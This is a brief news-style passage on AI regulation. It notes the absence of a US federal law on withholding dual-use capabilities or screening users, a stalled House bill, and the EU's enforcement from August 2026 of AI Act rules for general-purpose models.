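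No general federal law governs whether American developers withhold a dual-use capability or screen its users. A bill to create a light national framework has stalled in the House, according to Enterprise DNA, which counts 14 sets of state AI rules. The European Union began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't prescribe withholding or screening for a particular capability.
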